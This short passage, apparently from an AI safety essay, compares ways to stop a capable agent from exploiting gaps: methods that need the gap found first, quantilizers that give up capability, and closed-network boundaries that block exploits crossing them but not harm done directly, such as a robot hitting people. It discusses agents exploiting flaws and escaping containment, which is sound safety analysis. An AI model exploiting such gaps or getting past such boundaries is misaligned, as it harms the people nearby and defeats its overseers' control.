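Most methods that sacrifice little performance require someone to find the gap first. Quantilizers work against unknown gaps, but they give up most of what a very capable agent could add. Independent boundaries come closest to avoiding this tradeoff, because a closed network stops both foreseen and unforeseen exploits. But they only stop harm that has to cross the boundary, so they can't keep a robot that works among people from hitting them.
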